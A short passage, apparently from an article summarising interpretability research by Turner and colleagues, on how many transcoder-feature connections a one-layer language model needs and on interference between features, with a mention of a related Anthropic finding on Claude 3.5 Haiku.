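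These results weaken the case for reading weights without data, because both measures require running the model on a great deal of text. The model also remains complex after interference is removed. Keeping 90% of the total benefit would take about 2.4% of the connections, or 8 million, which is nearly three times the original model's parameter count. Keeping 99% would take 45 million. Turner and colleagues suspect that better units than tokens and transcoder features would need far fewer connections.

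Turner and colleagues chose a one-layer model because the helpfulness test takes too much compute to run on large ones. Anthropic had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Interference would produce such connections, but nobody has measured how they affect the model's loss.
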